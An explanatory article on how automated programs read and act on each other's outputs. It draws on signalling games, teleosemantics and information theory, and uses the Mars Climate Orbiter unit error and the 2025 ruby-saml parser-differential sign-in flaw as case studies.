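# Machine-to-machine interpretation: how automated processes read and act on each other's outputs without a human reader

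## What it means for one program to read another's output

In machine-to-machine interpretation, one program takes in the output of another and acts on it before any person has looked at it. Businesses have worked this way for decades. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 161-2, Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), a notice from the US standards agency about the exchange of business documents between computers, the usual processing of a received message is "by computer only". People typically step in only for errors, quality review and special situations. The notice already listed hotel bookings, insurance claims and tax filings among the uses. More recently, the programs at one or both ends have included language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to text.

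Failures in these exchanges can be hard to find, because each program may have done exactly what its authors wrote it to do.

### A shop and its supplier

Suppose a grocer's stock program counts bottles of olive oil. It subtracts one at each sale and adds each delivery that a clerk scans in. Every night it sends the supplier a short record with a product code, a date and the number on hand. Nobody at either firm reads this record. The supplier's ordering program checks the number and, if it is below 24, orders enough bottles to bring the shop up to 60.

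The stock program is the *producer*, whose output another component takes as input. The ordering program is the *consumer*, which takes in that output and acts on it. The *message* is what passes between them. Here it is a record with three fields, but elsewhere it may be a file, a single number, a score, a report or a vector (a list of numbers). *Interpretation* means only that the consumer maps the message to a state or action. When the field holds a 6, for example, the ordering program maps it to an order for 54 bottles. Neither "interpretation" nor "read" implies that the program understands anything.

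The order for 54 bottles then goes to a warehouse program, which prints a picking list, and from there to an invoicing program. A series of components in which each acts on the output of an earlier one is a *pipeline*. Most components in a pipeline consume one message and produce the next. They also tend to leave *traces*, which are records of their own working. The ordering program's trace might be a log line with the time, the 6 and the 54. A language model's trace might be a transcript, or the model's internal activity while it ran. A trace becomes a message once another program takes it as input. Some pipelines also contain *agents*, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, often by using other software. The messages between agents are frequently ordinary prose.

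For the ordering program to interpret the 6 correctly, both firms have to assume that it counts single bottles, includes the storeroom, and describes the shop at closing time. These assumptions are part of the *convention*, which is everything both sides must take for granted for the consumer to read the message as the producer's designers intended. Some of the convention is written down. The 1996 notice requires, at minimum, standards for the syntax of messages, the definitions of their data elements, the types of message, and the control data at either end. These standards leave options open, so trading partners also adopt "implementation conventions" that settle the format completely before the first message is sent. The rest of the convention may be unwritten. NIST elsewhere describes these messages as built to trigger a computer process and not for people to read. This removes one safeguard,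 because a clerk who saw a bare 6 might ask what it counted, while the ordering program will check only if a programmer has written it to do so.

### Format, meaning and truth

A program reading a message can be wrong about its format, its meaning under the convention, or whether it is true. The same shop can illustrate each error. In the table, a case of oil holds 12 bottles.

| Field holds | Shop's program counts in | Oil actually in the shop | Supplier's program | Outcome |
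|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | bottles | 6 bottles | orders 54 | 60 bottles, as planned |
| six | bottles | 6 bottles | rejects the record | format failure, no order |
| 6 | cases | 72 bottles | orders 54 | meaning failure, 126 bottles |
| 6 | bottles | 30 bottles | orders 54 | truth failure, 84 bottles |

The 30 bottles are there because a clerk forgot to scan yesterday's delivery of 24. The number is wrong, even though it stands for the same thing in both programs.

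A *format check* tests whether a message has the right shape, for instance whether the field holds a whole number between 0 and 500. It rejects the word "six" but accepts the digit 6 in all three situations, because the supplier receives an identical record in each. A *meaning check* tests whether the consumer maps a message to the state that the producer's designers intended, or to the actual state of affairs. This requires information beyond the record. Comparing the 6 with the shop's data definition would expose the mix-up over cases, but not the forgotten delivery. To detect that, the supplier needs *independent evidence*, which is information about the facts that did not pass through the component under test. Examples are a clerk's count of the shelf and the supplier's own delivery note, which shows 24 bottles dropped off the day before.

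Whether a number is correct also depends on the convention for reading it. A 6 from the shop that counts in cases is correct only as a number of cases, so nobody can check it before settling what it counts. Engineers can overlook this for months when the number looks reasonable under both readings, as in the next case, the Mars Climate Orbiter (1999), where a number was read in the wrong unit.

### Coordination without understanding

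In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis gave the problem of how conventions arise its standard form, using a simple game whose players were rational agents with thoughts of their own. Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of a later book, worked out how much of the game still works without intelligent players. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, points out that Lewis's assumption of rational agents limited the model's influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning from the ground up, and that Skyrms removed that assumption.

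In each round of the signaling game that Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès describe in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), a sender observes a state of the world that the receiver cannot see and picks a signal. The receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Both then collect a payoff that depends on the state and the act. No signal is tied to any state when play begins. The smallest version, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls the atomic 2-game, has two equally probable states, two signals and two acts. Both players get a reward of 1 when the act suits the state and nothing otherwise.

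Let the states be "low" and "stocked", the signals A and B, and the acts "ship" and "hold". A sender that uses both signals can follow one of two rules:

- S1: send A when low, B when stocked.
- S2: send B when low, A when stocked.

A receiver that responds to the signals also has two:

- R1: ship on A, hold on B.
- R2: ship on B, hold on A.

The average reward per round is then as follows.

| | R1 | R2 |
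|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 |

Lewis called the two perfect pairings, S1 with R1 and S2 with R2, signalling systems. They are equally good, because swapping A and B throughout leaves every payoff the same. Skyrms therefore treats the meaning of the signals in this game as purely conventional.

The players don't need to understand any of this. Skyrms describes a learning process that a person could run with four urns of coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls for the two signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the two acts. Each player moves by drawing from the urn for the current state or signal, and after a success adds another ball of the colour just drawn. Each urn starts with one ball of each colour, so the chance of success is one half. Suppose that in the first round the shop is low, the sender draws A, and the receiver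 draws "ship", which succeeds. The "low" urn now holds two A balls and one B, and the A urn holds two "ship" balls and one "hold". The next time the shop is low, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. When the shop is stocked, the chance has fallen to about 42%, because the sender still draws A half the time and A is now more likely to bring a shipment. The average over both states is 51.4%, slightly better than chance. Skyrms cites a 2008 proof by Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov that, over repeated rounds, the process converges on a signalling system with probability one.

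That proof covers only the smallest game. With more states, the same learning sometimes settles on a system that uses one signal for two states. But the small game is enough to show that perfect coordination does not require understanding on either side. Two urn-drawers learn to coordinate as the stock program and the ordering program do, and the programs have the advantage of being designed to work together.

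When S1 is paired with R2, the sender sends A if the shop is low, and the receiver holds. If the shop is stocked, the sender sends B, and the receiver ships. The receiver takes the wrong action in every round, but an inspector who compared its trace with its rule would find no error, because it follows the rule exactly. Skyrms uses this pairing to show that the amount of information in a signal is not enough for communication. Signal A identifies the state and predicts the act with certainty, but the act is wrong for that state. His criterion for perfect transmission is that the receiver acts just as it would with direct knowledge of the state, and an inspector cannot apply that criterion without looking at the state.

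*A model of interaction semantics* (2020) raises a related objection to measuring meaning by quantity, which is that two signals can each carry one bit about a receiver's actions but mean very different things. "Ship oil" and "call the fire brigade" could score the same on that measure.

### Who is mistaken when the two sides disagree

In the shop that counts in cases, the stock program sent a 6 and the supplier's ordering program treated it as six bottles. One natural way to decide what the 6 meant is to check the stock program's specification. If it defines the field as cases on hand, then the message correctly reported six cases, or 72 bottles, and the ordering program misread it.

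The other answer, best known from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that a message's meaning depends on its consumer. Her theory belongs to a family that explains what a sign represents by the biological functions of the systems that make or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers, which selection or learning has shaped to cooperate. The message's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way, meaning the way it worked on the past occasions that account for the consumer's existence. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the splash means danger. In the shop example, the 6 means six bottles, because the ordering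 rule brings the stock up to 60 only when the number counts bottles. The message was therefore false. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* summarises Millikan as holding that a producer's job is to send a sign exactly when the consumer's condition holds, and the stock program sent a 6 when there were 72 bottles in the shop.

So one account treats as a misreading what the other treats as a false report. Philosophers have debated this disagreement using the example of a frog. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving crosses its view, and the frog shoots out its tongue. On Millikan's account, the signal is false if an experimenter dangles a dummy, because the signal means frog food and there is none. Karen Neander, who ties content to what the producing system has the function of responding to, holds that the signal means something small,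 dark and moving, so the frog's visual system has made no error.

On Millikan's consumer-based account, a message's meaning depends on the use that explains why the arrangement exists, not on whatever the consumer currently does with the message. Suppose the two programs exchanged bottle counts for five years, and then an update at the supplier made the ordering program treat them as cases. The 6 still means six bottles on this account, and the ordering program is malfunctioning. A specification that defines the field as bottles gives the same result. The results differ when established use conflicts with the current specification. For example, the shop might switch to cases and publish a new data definition that the supplier never installs. The supplier's program is then in error according to the specification, but judged by established use, the shop has begun to send false messages.

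Millikan's followers and critics disagree about how much a signal's consumer determines its content. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines what the call means. Ulrich Stegmann goes further in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2022) and argues that consumers alone determine content, partly because many animal signals lack the cooperation that Millikan's theory requires. Millikan rejects a purely consumer-based reading of her own view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and in recent work often stresses the producer's complementary role.

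One reason for reluctance is that defining content by its usefulness to the consumer can make the content too specific. Vervet monkeys give a distinct call for leopards that sends others up into the trees. Withrington argues that climbing benefits them only when the leopard is hungry or has cubs to feed, so on a strict benefit-based theory the call would mean "hungry leopard", which no vervet can detect from its lookout. Similarly, an order for 54 bottles benefits the shop only if it will still be trading next week, so on the strict theory a 6 from a shop about to close would be false even with exactly six bottles on the shelf. Withrington adds a condition on the producer's side, requiring the content to be among the causes that set off the signal.

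It is also hard to say what the producer's message is about, because the stock program responds to scans and has no contact with bottles. If its message means only "scanned deliveries minus scanned sales equals 6", then the message is true even on the night when the clerk forgot to scan 24 bottles, and the program can hardly ever be wrong. Neander answers the corresponding problem about eyes and reflected light by arguing that the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. Similarly, the stock program's designers had it track scans in order to track bottles, so the 6 is about bottles. But this answer depends on the designers' purpose, which is not contained in the code.

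For software, a written agreement between the two firms, where one exists, seems preferable to either theory. Without a specification, an agreement or a history of successful use, there may be no fact about which side erred. In the S1 and R2 pairing, either player could restore perfect coordination by switching. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) accordingly treats meaning in such games as a property of the whole signal system. Who pays for the 54 unwanted bottles is a separate question, for which a court would look to the contract. NIST observes that a purchase order can be a legally binding obligation.

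### What a later stage cannot recover

Reading a message with the wrong convention garbles it but leaves its information intact. Other failures destroy some of the information, and information theory gives a limit on how much any later component can recover.

The relevant quantity is mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit here is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The definition is

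I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(x,y) is the probability that the two occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If X and Y are unrelated, the fraction is 1 for every pair, its logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

Suppose the number of bottles in the shop, X, is 0, 10, 40 or 50, each with probability 1/4. A program that sends the exact number conveys 2 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of four. Suppose instead that the shop's program sends a message, Y, that is "low" for 0 or 10 and "fine" for 40 or 50. Four pairs of X and Y can occur, each with probability 1/4. For each pair, p(x) · p(y) is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the ratio p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The mutual information is therefore 4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1 bit. The message omits the other bit, which distinguishes 0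 bottles from 10 and 40 from 50.

Let Z be whatever the next component computes from Y. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on Y alone, and Y on X, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses two ways to add up the information that Y and Z together give about X: what Y gives plus what Z adds once Y is known, or what Z gives plus what Y adds once Z is known. Since Z comes from Y alone, it adds nothing once Y is known. So I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus what Y adds once Z is known, which is never negative. This holds whether the processing is random or follows fixed rules. If a faulty link flips "low" and "fine" a quarter of the time, the supplier ends up with about 0.19 bits, and no later computation can bring that back to 1 bit.

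The theorem depends on the condition "from Y alone". If the supplier's driver also notes whether the shelf was bare, that note separates 0 from 10, and together with the shop's message it gives 1.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the supplier now has another source of information about the shelf. Without one, a later component can produce more detail but not more information about the shelf. A language model that received only "low" could write a fluent stock report giving ten bottles on hand, but in this example that figure would be right only half the time. General knowledge about shops might improve the guess if some levels were more common than others, but it would not reveal which level this shop had reached tonight. Likewise, a test that takes in only the message cannot add to the information the message already carries about the shelf.

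The inequality limits the quantity of information, not its accuracy. The receiver that follows R2 against S1 has the full bit available but is wrong every time. For messages that consist of probabilities, Godfrey-Smith suggests a separate measure of a message's distance from the truth, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual state. A forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for three states is 1 bit from the truth if the second state is actual, and about 2.3 bits away if the first is. Processing that adds no information can still be useful, as when a program decodes a file or sorts a list so that the next component can use it.

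The two kinds of failure therefore need different repairs. An auditor who learns that the shop has been counting in cases can correct five years of records by multiplying by twelve. If the shop had recorded only "low" or "fine", the auditor could not reconstruct any night's count without the shop's till and delivery records.

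## A number read in the wrong unit: the Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

The Mars Climate Orbiter was a NASA spacecraft for studying the weather on Mars from orbit and relaying radio signals for a second craft, the Mars Polar Lander. It left Earth on 11 December 1998. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver had built it and ran its day-to-day operations, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its position and course. On 23 September 1999 it arrived at Mars about 170 km too low, fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and never made contact again.

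NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) traced the loss to a file that passed between the two teams' software. The file's numbers were in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds.

### From a thruster firing to a trajectory

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the craft. Its solar array stuck out on one side, so sunlight pushed on the craft unevenly, and the wheels absorbed the resulting twist by storing more and more momentum. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could shed momentum, a procedure called angular momentum desaturation. Each firing also nudged the craft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to account for this.

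The data took this route:

1. The thrusters fired, and the spacecraft radioed data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", processed the data using a figure for each thruster's performance. Its output included the impulse, which is force multiplied by time.
3. SM_FORCES put the results into the Angular Momentum Desaturation file, or AMD file.
4. JPL's navigation software took in data from the file and modelled the effect of each firing on the craft's motion.
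5. The navigators combined this model with radio tracking to estimate the trajectory.

In this case, SM_FORCES was the producer, the AMD file was the message, and the navigation software was the consumer. A Software Interface Specification set the file's layout and required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote the values in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

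Suppose the file holds the value 1.00 for one firing. The change in the orbiter's velocity is the impulse divided by its mass, which was 629 kg at launch. The figures below do not come from a real firing.

| | As the navigation software read it | As SM_FORCES calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the file | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unit | newton-seconds | pound-force seconds |
| Impulse | 1.00 N·s | 4.45 N·s |
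| Change in velocity | 1.59 mm/s | 7.07 mm/s |

The estimate is missing about 5.5 millimetres per second. A craft that drifts at this speed for a day ends up about 470 metres from where the software places it, and after 100 days about 47 km, if nothing else acts on it. Desaturation firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigation team expected, according to the board. The original plan was to flip the craft by 180 degrees every day so that the twisting effect of sunlight cancelled out. Engineers later judged this "barbecue" mode unnecessary and dropped it, but nobody told the navigators what the change meant for the trajectory.

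The ground software's figures were too small, because the same push is a smaller number in pound-force seconds than in newton-seconds. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a training case study, gets the direction of the error backwards when it describes the software as increasing the figures by a factor of 4.45.

### Two faults in the same file

For about four months after launch, the navigators could not use the AMD file because it had other errors, several in its format and some in how it specified the craft's orientation. Instead, the contractor emailed them whenever a desaturation was taking place, and they modelled its effect from the timing. Programmers fixed these errors, and the navigators began using the file in April 1999.

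Fixing the format left the unit error in place and, in effect, let the wrong numbers into the trajectory estimate. Like the shop's 6, a value of 1.00 passes a format check in either unit. A limit on plausible values would have helped only if it was tight enough to distinguish 1.00 from 4.45, and a programmer would already need a good idea of the right answer to set such a limit.

A program usually cannot process a file in the wrong format, so work stops and someone has to find out why. If the format is right but the meaning is wrong, the program keeps running and produces a result that looks like any other, and the fault shows up only if someone compares that result with evidence from elsewhere. The orbiter's file is not a perfect example, because its orientation mistakes may also have been errors of meaning, and the board does not explain how the teams found them. But the unit error fits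 the pattern closely. Within a week of first using the file, the navigators could see that its data underestimated the effect of the thruster firings, but only because they had tracking data to compare it with.

In principle, an engineer could easily have checked the unit before launch by giving SM_FORCES data for a thruster firing whose impulse was already known in newton-seconds and following the number through to the navigation software. The board found no sign that anyone had completed such an end-to-end test. The developers had the interface specification but did not use it properly when writing or testing the program.

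### What the tracking could show

Radio tracking provided independent evidence of the craft's motion because it did not rely on SM_FORCES. The navigators measured the Doppler shift of the radio signal, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the receiver. Motion across the line of sight barely changes the frequency, so tracking was poor at detecting the effect of a desaturation, when most of the orbiter's thrust pointed across the line of sight from Earth.

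If a thrust points 80 degrees away from the line of sight, for example, only about 17% of the velocity change lies along that line. The Doppler measurement would then show less than 1 mm/s of the 5.5 mm/s missing in the worked example. The navigators detected an error of this sort but did not fully understand its significance. The thrust was also mostly perpendicular to the craft's flight path, and the hidden error accumulated in a direction that brought the orbiter closer to Mars.

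Other signs of trouble appeared as the craft approached Mars. The team calculated its path from Doppler and distance measurements together, from Doppler alone and from distance alone. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the orbiter nearer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. A further method, which tracks a second spacecraft already at Mars at nearly the same time, was planned for the Polar Lander but was not operating when the orbiter arrived. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) describes relying on Earth-based tracking of a single craft as a considerable risk, because small disturbances could build up unobserved over a long voyage.

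The orbiter was already sending the best evidence of the error to Earth. Its onboard software correctly calculated the velocity change from each desaturation in metric units, and the craft routinely transmitted the results. These should have differed from the velocity changes derived from the AMD file by the same factor of 4.45 at every firing, and an engineer would have had a good chance of recognising that number. But the navigators did not learn that the onboard data existed until long after launch. The board concluded that an early comparison of these data with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

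### The approach to Mars

On 8 September 1999 the navigators calculated the last planned course correction, which the craft carried out a week later. The correction was meant to bring the orbiter to within 226 km of the surface at its first closest approach. Estimates of that altitude then fell as the craft neared Mars.

| Time | Closest approach to the surface |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last correction, 8 September | 226 km |
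| Estimates in the week after the correction | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine fired | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected units | 57 km |

Engineers thought the craft could survive down to 80 km. Even the last estimate before the engine fired was above that limit, though by only 30 km. It was also the navigators' most accurate estimate, because the tracking data by then showed the strong pull of Mars's gravity on the craft.

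The mission plan included a fifth course correction for emergencies, which might have saved the orbiter. The team discussed it shortly before the engine was due to fire, but let the original sequence run. Nobody had done the analysis or tests for the correction or written the procedures, and the sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time to send the commands and check the result. A change might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when the Polar Lander needed it as a relay.

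The engine started at 09:00:46 UTC. The signal disappeared at 09:04:52, 49 seconds before the spacecraft should have passed behind the planet. The spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun. Signs of the error had been there for more than five months when the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September about the discrepancies in the velocity data. By 29 September they had found the factor of 4.45.

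### People with doubts and no formal report

People were watching while the machines exchanged data, and the navigators had concerns about the trajectory throughout the spring and summer of 1999. They raised these concerns by email and in conversation, but did not use JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have kept the problem on record until someone resolved it. According to the board's second report, nobody formally reported the anomalies affecting the desaturation software.

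The navigators were also in a poor position to interpret what they saw. They had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software and had not attended the main design reviews. The operations project was flying three Mars missions at once, and the orbiter had a single navigator, supported by the team's lead. The navigators assumed the craft closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter that the same project was flying. That assumption may also have led them to trust the units. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Noel Hinners, then a Lockheed Martin vice president, said data exchanges for Global Surveyor had been entirely metric.

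The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* reports that managers would not respond to the navigators until they could "prove the probe was off course". The claim warrants some caution because the same article wrongly gives the unit error as a factor of about three, and the board's reports describe a failure to communicate more than a refusal to listen. If the account is accurate, managers demanded proof from the people who had the least information about the file.

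The people in the chain had good reasons for doubt, but nobody had the job of opening the file and checking what 1.00 stood for. The navigators saw the effects of the numbers without knowing how SM_FORCES produced them. The engineers in Denver knew the spacecraft but did not understand what was worrying the navigators.

### The coding error and the missing checks

The board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the code of SM_FORCES. Six weeks earlier, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, had said in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering and its checks to detect it.

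Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a root cause. The NASA procedures that the board followed define it as the first act or omission in the chain of events that policy, procedure or a person's adherence to them could have controlled. A failure to catch an error comes after the error, so it cannot be the root cause in this sense. But even by this definition, the coding error is an odd choice of root cause. The second report calls the development team's inexperience a key factor in the error and finds that its new members were inadequately trained. Managers could have controlled both of these earlier problems.

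Weiler's explanation is the better guide to preventing another loss, because programmers will keep making mistakes like this one and a project has to survive them. It is most convincing about the work before launch, when an end-to-end test would very probably have revealed the wrong unit, and less so about the tracking, which was poorly suited to detecting a sideways push. The producer of the AMD file was still at fault, because the file violated a clear specification and the navigation software read it as both sides had agreed.

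Responsibility for the result was harder to assign. Thomas Gavin, a senior JPL manager, publicly accepted the laboratory's part in failing to detect the error. He also called it an "end-to-end process problem" and thought it unfair to rely on any one person (Lloyd, 1999, *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*). In slides that NASA published as *The Exploration of Mars* (2013), Hinners called the immediate causes technical and the root cause management. That view suits Lockheed Martin, whose program had the wrong unit, though his slides also describe the company bidding aggressively and cutting its costs to win the work. When the investigators asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. One answered that the flight operations manager was filling the role without the title.

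*Is Software Broken?* (Jolly, 2013) describes a Lockheed Martin review of software overruns and delays on several other spacecraft. The review found about 130 causes, mostly a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do rather than coding errors. The Mars Climate Orbiter fits this pattern only in part, because its interface requirement was correct and in writing. Jolly doubts that longer documents would solve the problem, and warns that a 200-page signed agreement for each interface could overwhelm a project. He recommends that teams exchange simulators and test hardware early, so they can try out the connection between two components before the mission depends on it.

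## One document, two readings: the ruby-saml sign-in flaw, 2025

The Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low because of a mismatch between two programs. Two parts of a single program can also interpret the same message differently if they read it with different tools. This happened in ruby-saml, a free library that websites use to sign people in. Until March 2025, an attacker with an ordinary account at an organisation could exploit the difference to sign in as somebody else.

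### How one service vouches for a user

With single sign-on, an employee signs in once, at a service called the identity provider, and can then use other services without separate passwords. When the employee opens one of them, the identity provider issues a document containing the employee's username or email address. That service's software reads the document and opens the matching account. GitHub, which hosts software projects, processes about a million of these documents every business day, far too many for people to read.

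The documents follow the SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) standard. They are written in XML, a text format that encloses each piece of data in labelled tags, which can sit inside other tags. The *assertion* is the part that identifies the user. It often reaches the service through the user's browser, where the user could change the name in it, so the identity provider protects it in two steps.

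The provider first computes a *digest* of the assertion, a short string derived from the text by a fixed, public procedure. Changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the digest. But anyone can run the procedure, so a digest alone is no evidence of who wrote the text. The provider therefore puts the digest in a small block and adds a *digital signature*, a number it computes from the block with a secret key. Other services can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different block without the secret key.

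The signature covers the block, and the digest inside the block covers the assertion, so a service has to check both. It also has to find the signature inside a document it has no reason to trust yet, and GitHub traces many flaws in SAML software to this circularity.

### Two parsers and four items

A *parser* is a program, or part of one, that turns a string of characters into a structure other code can use. An XML parser produces a tree of tags within tags. Two parsers for the same format usually agree on ordinary input but may differ on odd cases. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a message protocol for AI agents, gives an example from JSON, a common data format. One program that loads JSON rejects the number 1e400, shorthand for a 1 followed by 400 zeros, while another turns it into infinity.

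Ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, on the same document. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, an account by one of the researchers who found the flaw, suggests that the developers added Nokogiri for canonicalization. Canonicalization converts XML to a standard form so that differences in layout do not affect the digest. In each comparison, the checking code ended up taking one value from each parser.

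| Comparison | Item | Parser that supplied it | In a forged document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | Assertion | Nokogiri | forged, with the victim's name |
| Digest | Expected digest | REXML | computed by the attacker |
| Signature | Signed block | Nokogiri | genuine, from another document |
| Signature | Signature | REXML | genuine, from that same document |

The digest comparison succeeds because the attacker computed the expected digest from the forged assertion. The signature comparison also succeeds, because the identity provider signed that block, perhaps when the attacker last logged in under their own name.

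Call the assertion A and its digest H(A). Let R be the block that REXML found, from which ruby-saml took the expected digest, and let N be the block that Nokogiri found. The two comparisons established that

- H(A) equals the digest in R, and
- the signature is valid for N.

If R and N are the same block, these facts show that the identity provider approved A, but ruby-saml did not check that they were the same. The two parsers returned the same block for ordinary documents, so the omission made no difference. An attacker needed a document for which the parsers returned different blocks.

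### Discovery and repair

GitHub had stopped using ruby-saml in 2014, switching to its own code, and was considering a return. It invited selected outside researchers to attack test systems that ran the library, while its own security staff reviewed the code. On 4 November 2024 a researcher known as ahacker1 reported a working attack. Eight days later Peter Stöckli, whom GitHub Security Lab credits with discovering the second flaw, found another disagreement between the parsers, which made the planned repairs for the first one useless. The library's maintainer, Sixto Martín, received both reports on 14 November.

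The attack required one valid signature from the target organisation's identity provider. Any user of the organisation could obtain one by signing in, and sometimes the provider's public metadata contained one. The researchers found that GitLab, another code-hosting service, was exploitable. NVD's *CVE-2025-25292 Detail*, the entry for the second flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists "Interpretation Conflict" among the types of weakness. GitHub knew of no reliable way for an operator to tell whether anyone had used the flaws, and could only suggest looking for sign-ins from unexpected locations.

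The repair took almost four months. One early idea was to remove one of the parsers, but that would have broken other software that relied on the library. On 12 March 2025, Martín released two fixed versions, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0, which kept both parsers. RubyGems' *ruby-saml 1.18.1* (2025), the download page for the July 2025 release, still lists both parsers as requirements. The page also shows nearly 120 million downloads of the library across all versions.

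In December 2025 a new advisory reported that one of the repairs was incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail*, versions up to and including 1.12.4 were still vulnerable to an attack based on the second flaw, but 1.18.0 was not. A service that had installed 1.12.4 because of the March announcement had therefore remained exposed for almost nine months.

A companion advisory described a different fault in the same versions. Averlon's *CVE-2025-66568* explains that canonicalization of invalid XML could return an empty string, and ruby-saml then computed the digest of that string as if canonicalization had succeeded. The resulting digest did not depend on the assertion.

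### Acting on the verified reading

Using two parsers was risky, but GitHub considers the disconnect between the signature check and the digest check the more fundamental fault. Ruby-saml extracted a signed block and verified its signature, but then took the expected digest from a block it had found separately. If it had read the digest from the verified block, these attacks would have failed even with two parsers.

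After verification, a service should likewise take its information, including the username, only from the exact part that passed. If it searches the original document again for a name, it may find a different one. In general, a program should act only on the reading it verified, because a successful check of one structure is no evidence about another structure built from the same text.

GitHub eventually kept two complete SAML libraries, its own and ruby-saml, and runs both on every document. Unlike in the arrangement that caused the flaw, each library does the whole validation itself, and GitHub accepts a document only if both approve it. An attacker would need a single document that exploits a flaw in each library. GitHub has to maintain a second body of code, however, and the extra parsing code might contain other kinds of flaw.

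GitHub had first run the libraries side by side on live traffic, while its old code still decided who got in, and logged every difference, so it could find faults that nobody had suspected. In September 2024 it traced about 3% of the mismatches to accounts where the field for the expected issuer held an empty string. The old code skipped the check when the field was blank, while ruby-saml compared the issuer with the empty string. The trial also showed that the old code accepted documents with several assertions, while ruby-saml rejected such documents.

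### Whether anyone can prove that two parsers agree

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set a more demanding requirement. They argue that when components exchange data, the system's security depends on all of them parsing it the same way. In one of their examples, a certificate used to identify websites contained several names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two of the others, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

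Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates such a set. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it. For example, the rules "S becomes (S)S" and "S becomes nothing" generate all strings of properly matched brackets. Replacing the first rule with "S becomes S(S)" gives a different grammar for the same language.

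That pair is easy to settle, but the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the correct answer for every pair of context-free grammars. The usual proof relies on Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program P, one can mechanically write a context-free grammar that generates every string except complete records of a run in which P stops. If P never stops, no such records exist, and the grammar generates all strings. A program that could compare any two context-free grammars could therefore determine whether any given P stops, by comparing P's grammar with a simple one that generates all strings, which Turing's result rules out.

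If two grammars differ, a program that tries every string in order of length will eventually find a string that only one grammar generates, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends.

The answer changes for a more restricted kind of language. A pushdown automaton reads a string from left to right, using a fixed number of internal states and a stack from which it can use only the top item. In a *deterministic* pushdown automaton, at most one move is possible at any point. A nondeterministic one may have several possible moves, and it accepts a string if any series of them succeeds. Recognising mirror-image strings such as "abba" requires a nondeterministic automaton, because nothing in the string marks the middle.

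Nondeterministic pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages, so their equivalence is undecidable too. Seymour Ginsburg and Sheila Greibach asked in 1966 whether equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is. The proof won the 2002 Gödel Prize.

A decidable problem can still be very slow to solve. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) describes the complexity of the problem as "far from clear", with a wide gap between the known lower and upper bounds. In *LALBLC*, Henry and Sénizergues describe a working program that returns either a proof of equivalence or a string on which two automata differ. On the largest of seven equivalent examples, the fastest of five strategies finished in 66 seconds, and three had not finished after an hour. A plain search on five pairs that differed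 found the difference within about two seconds in four cases but ran out of time on the fifth, which took the fastest successful strategy 170 seconds.

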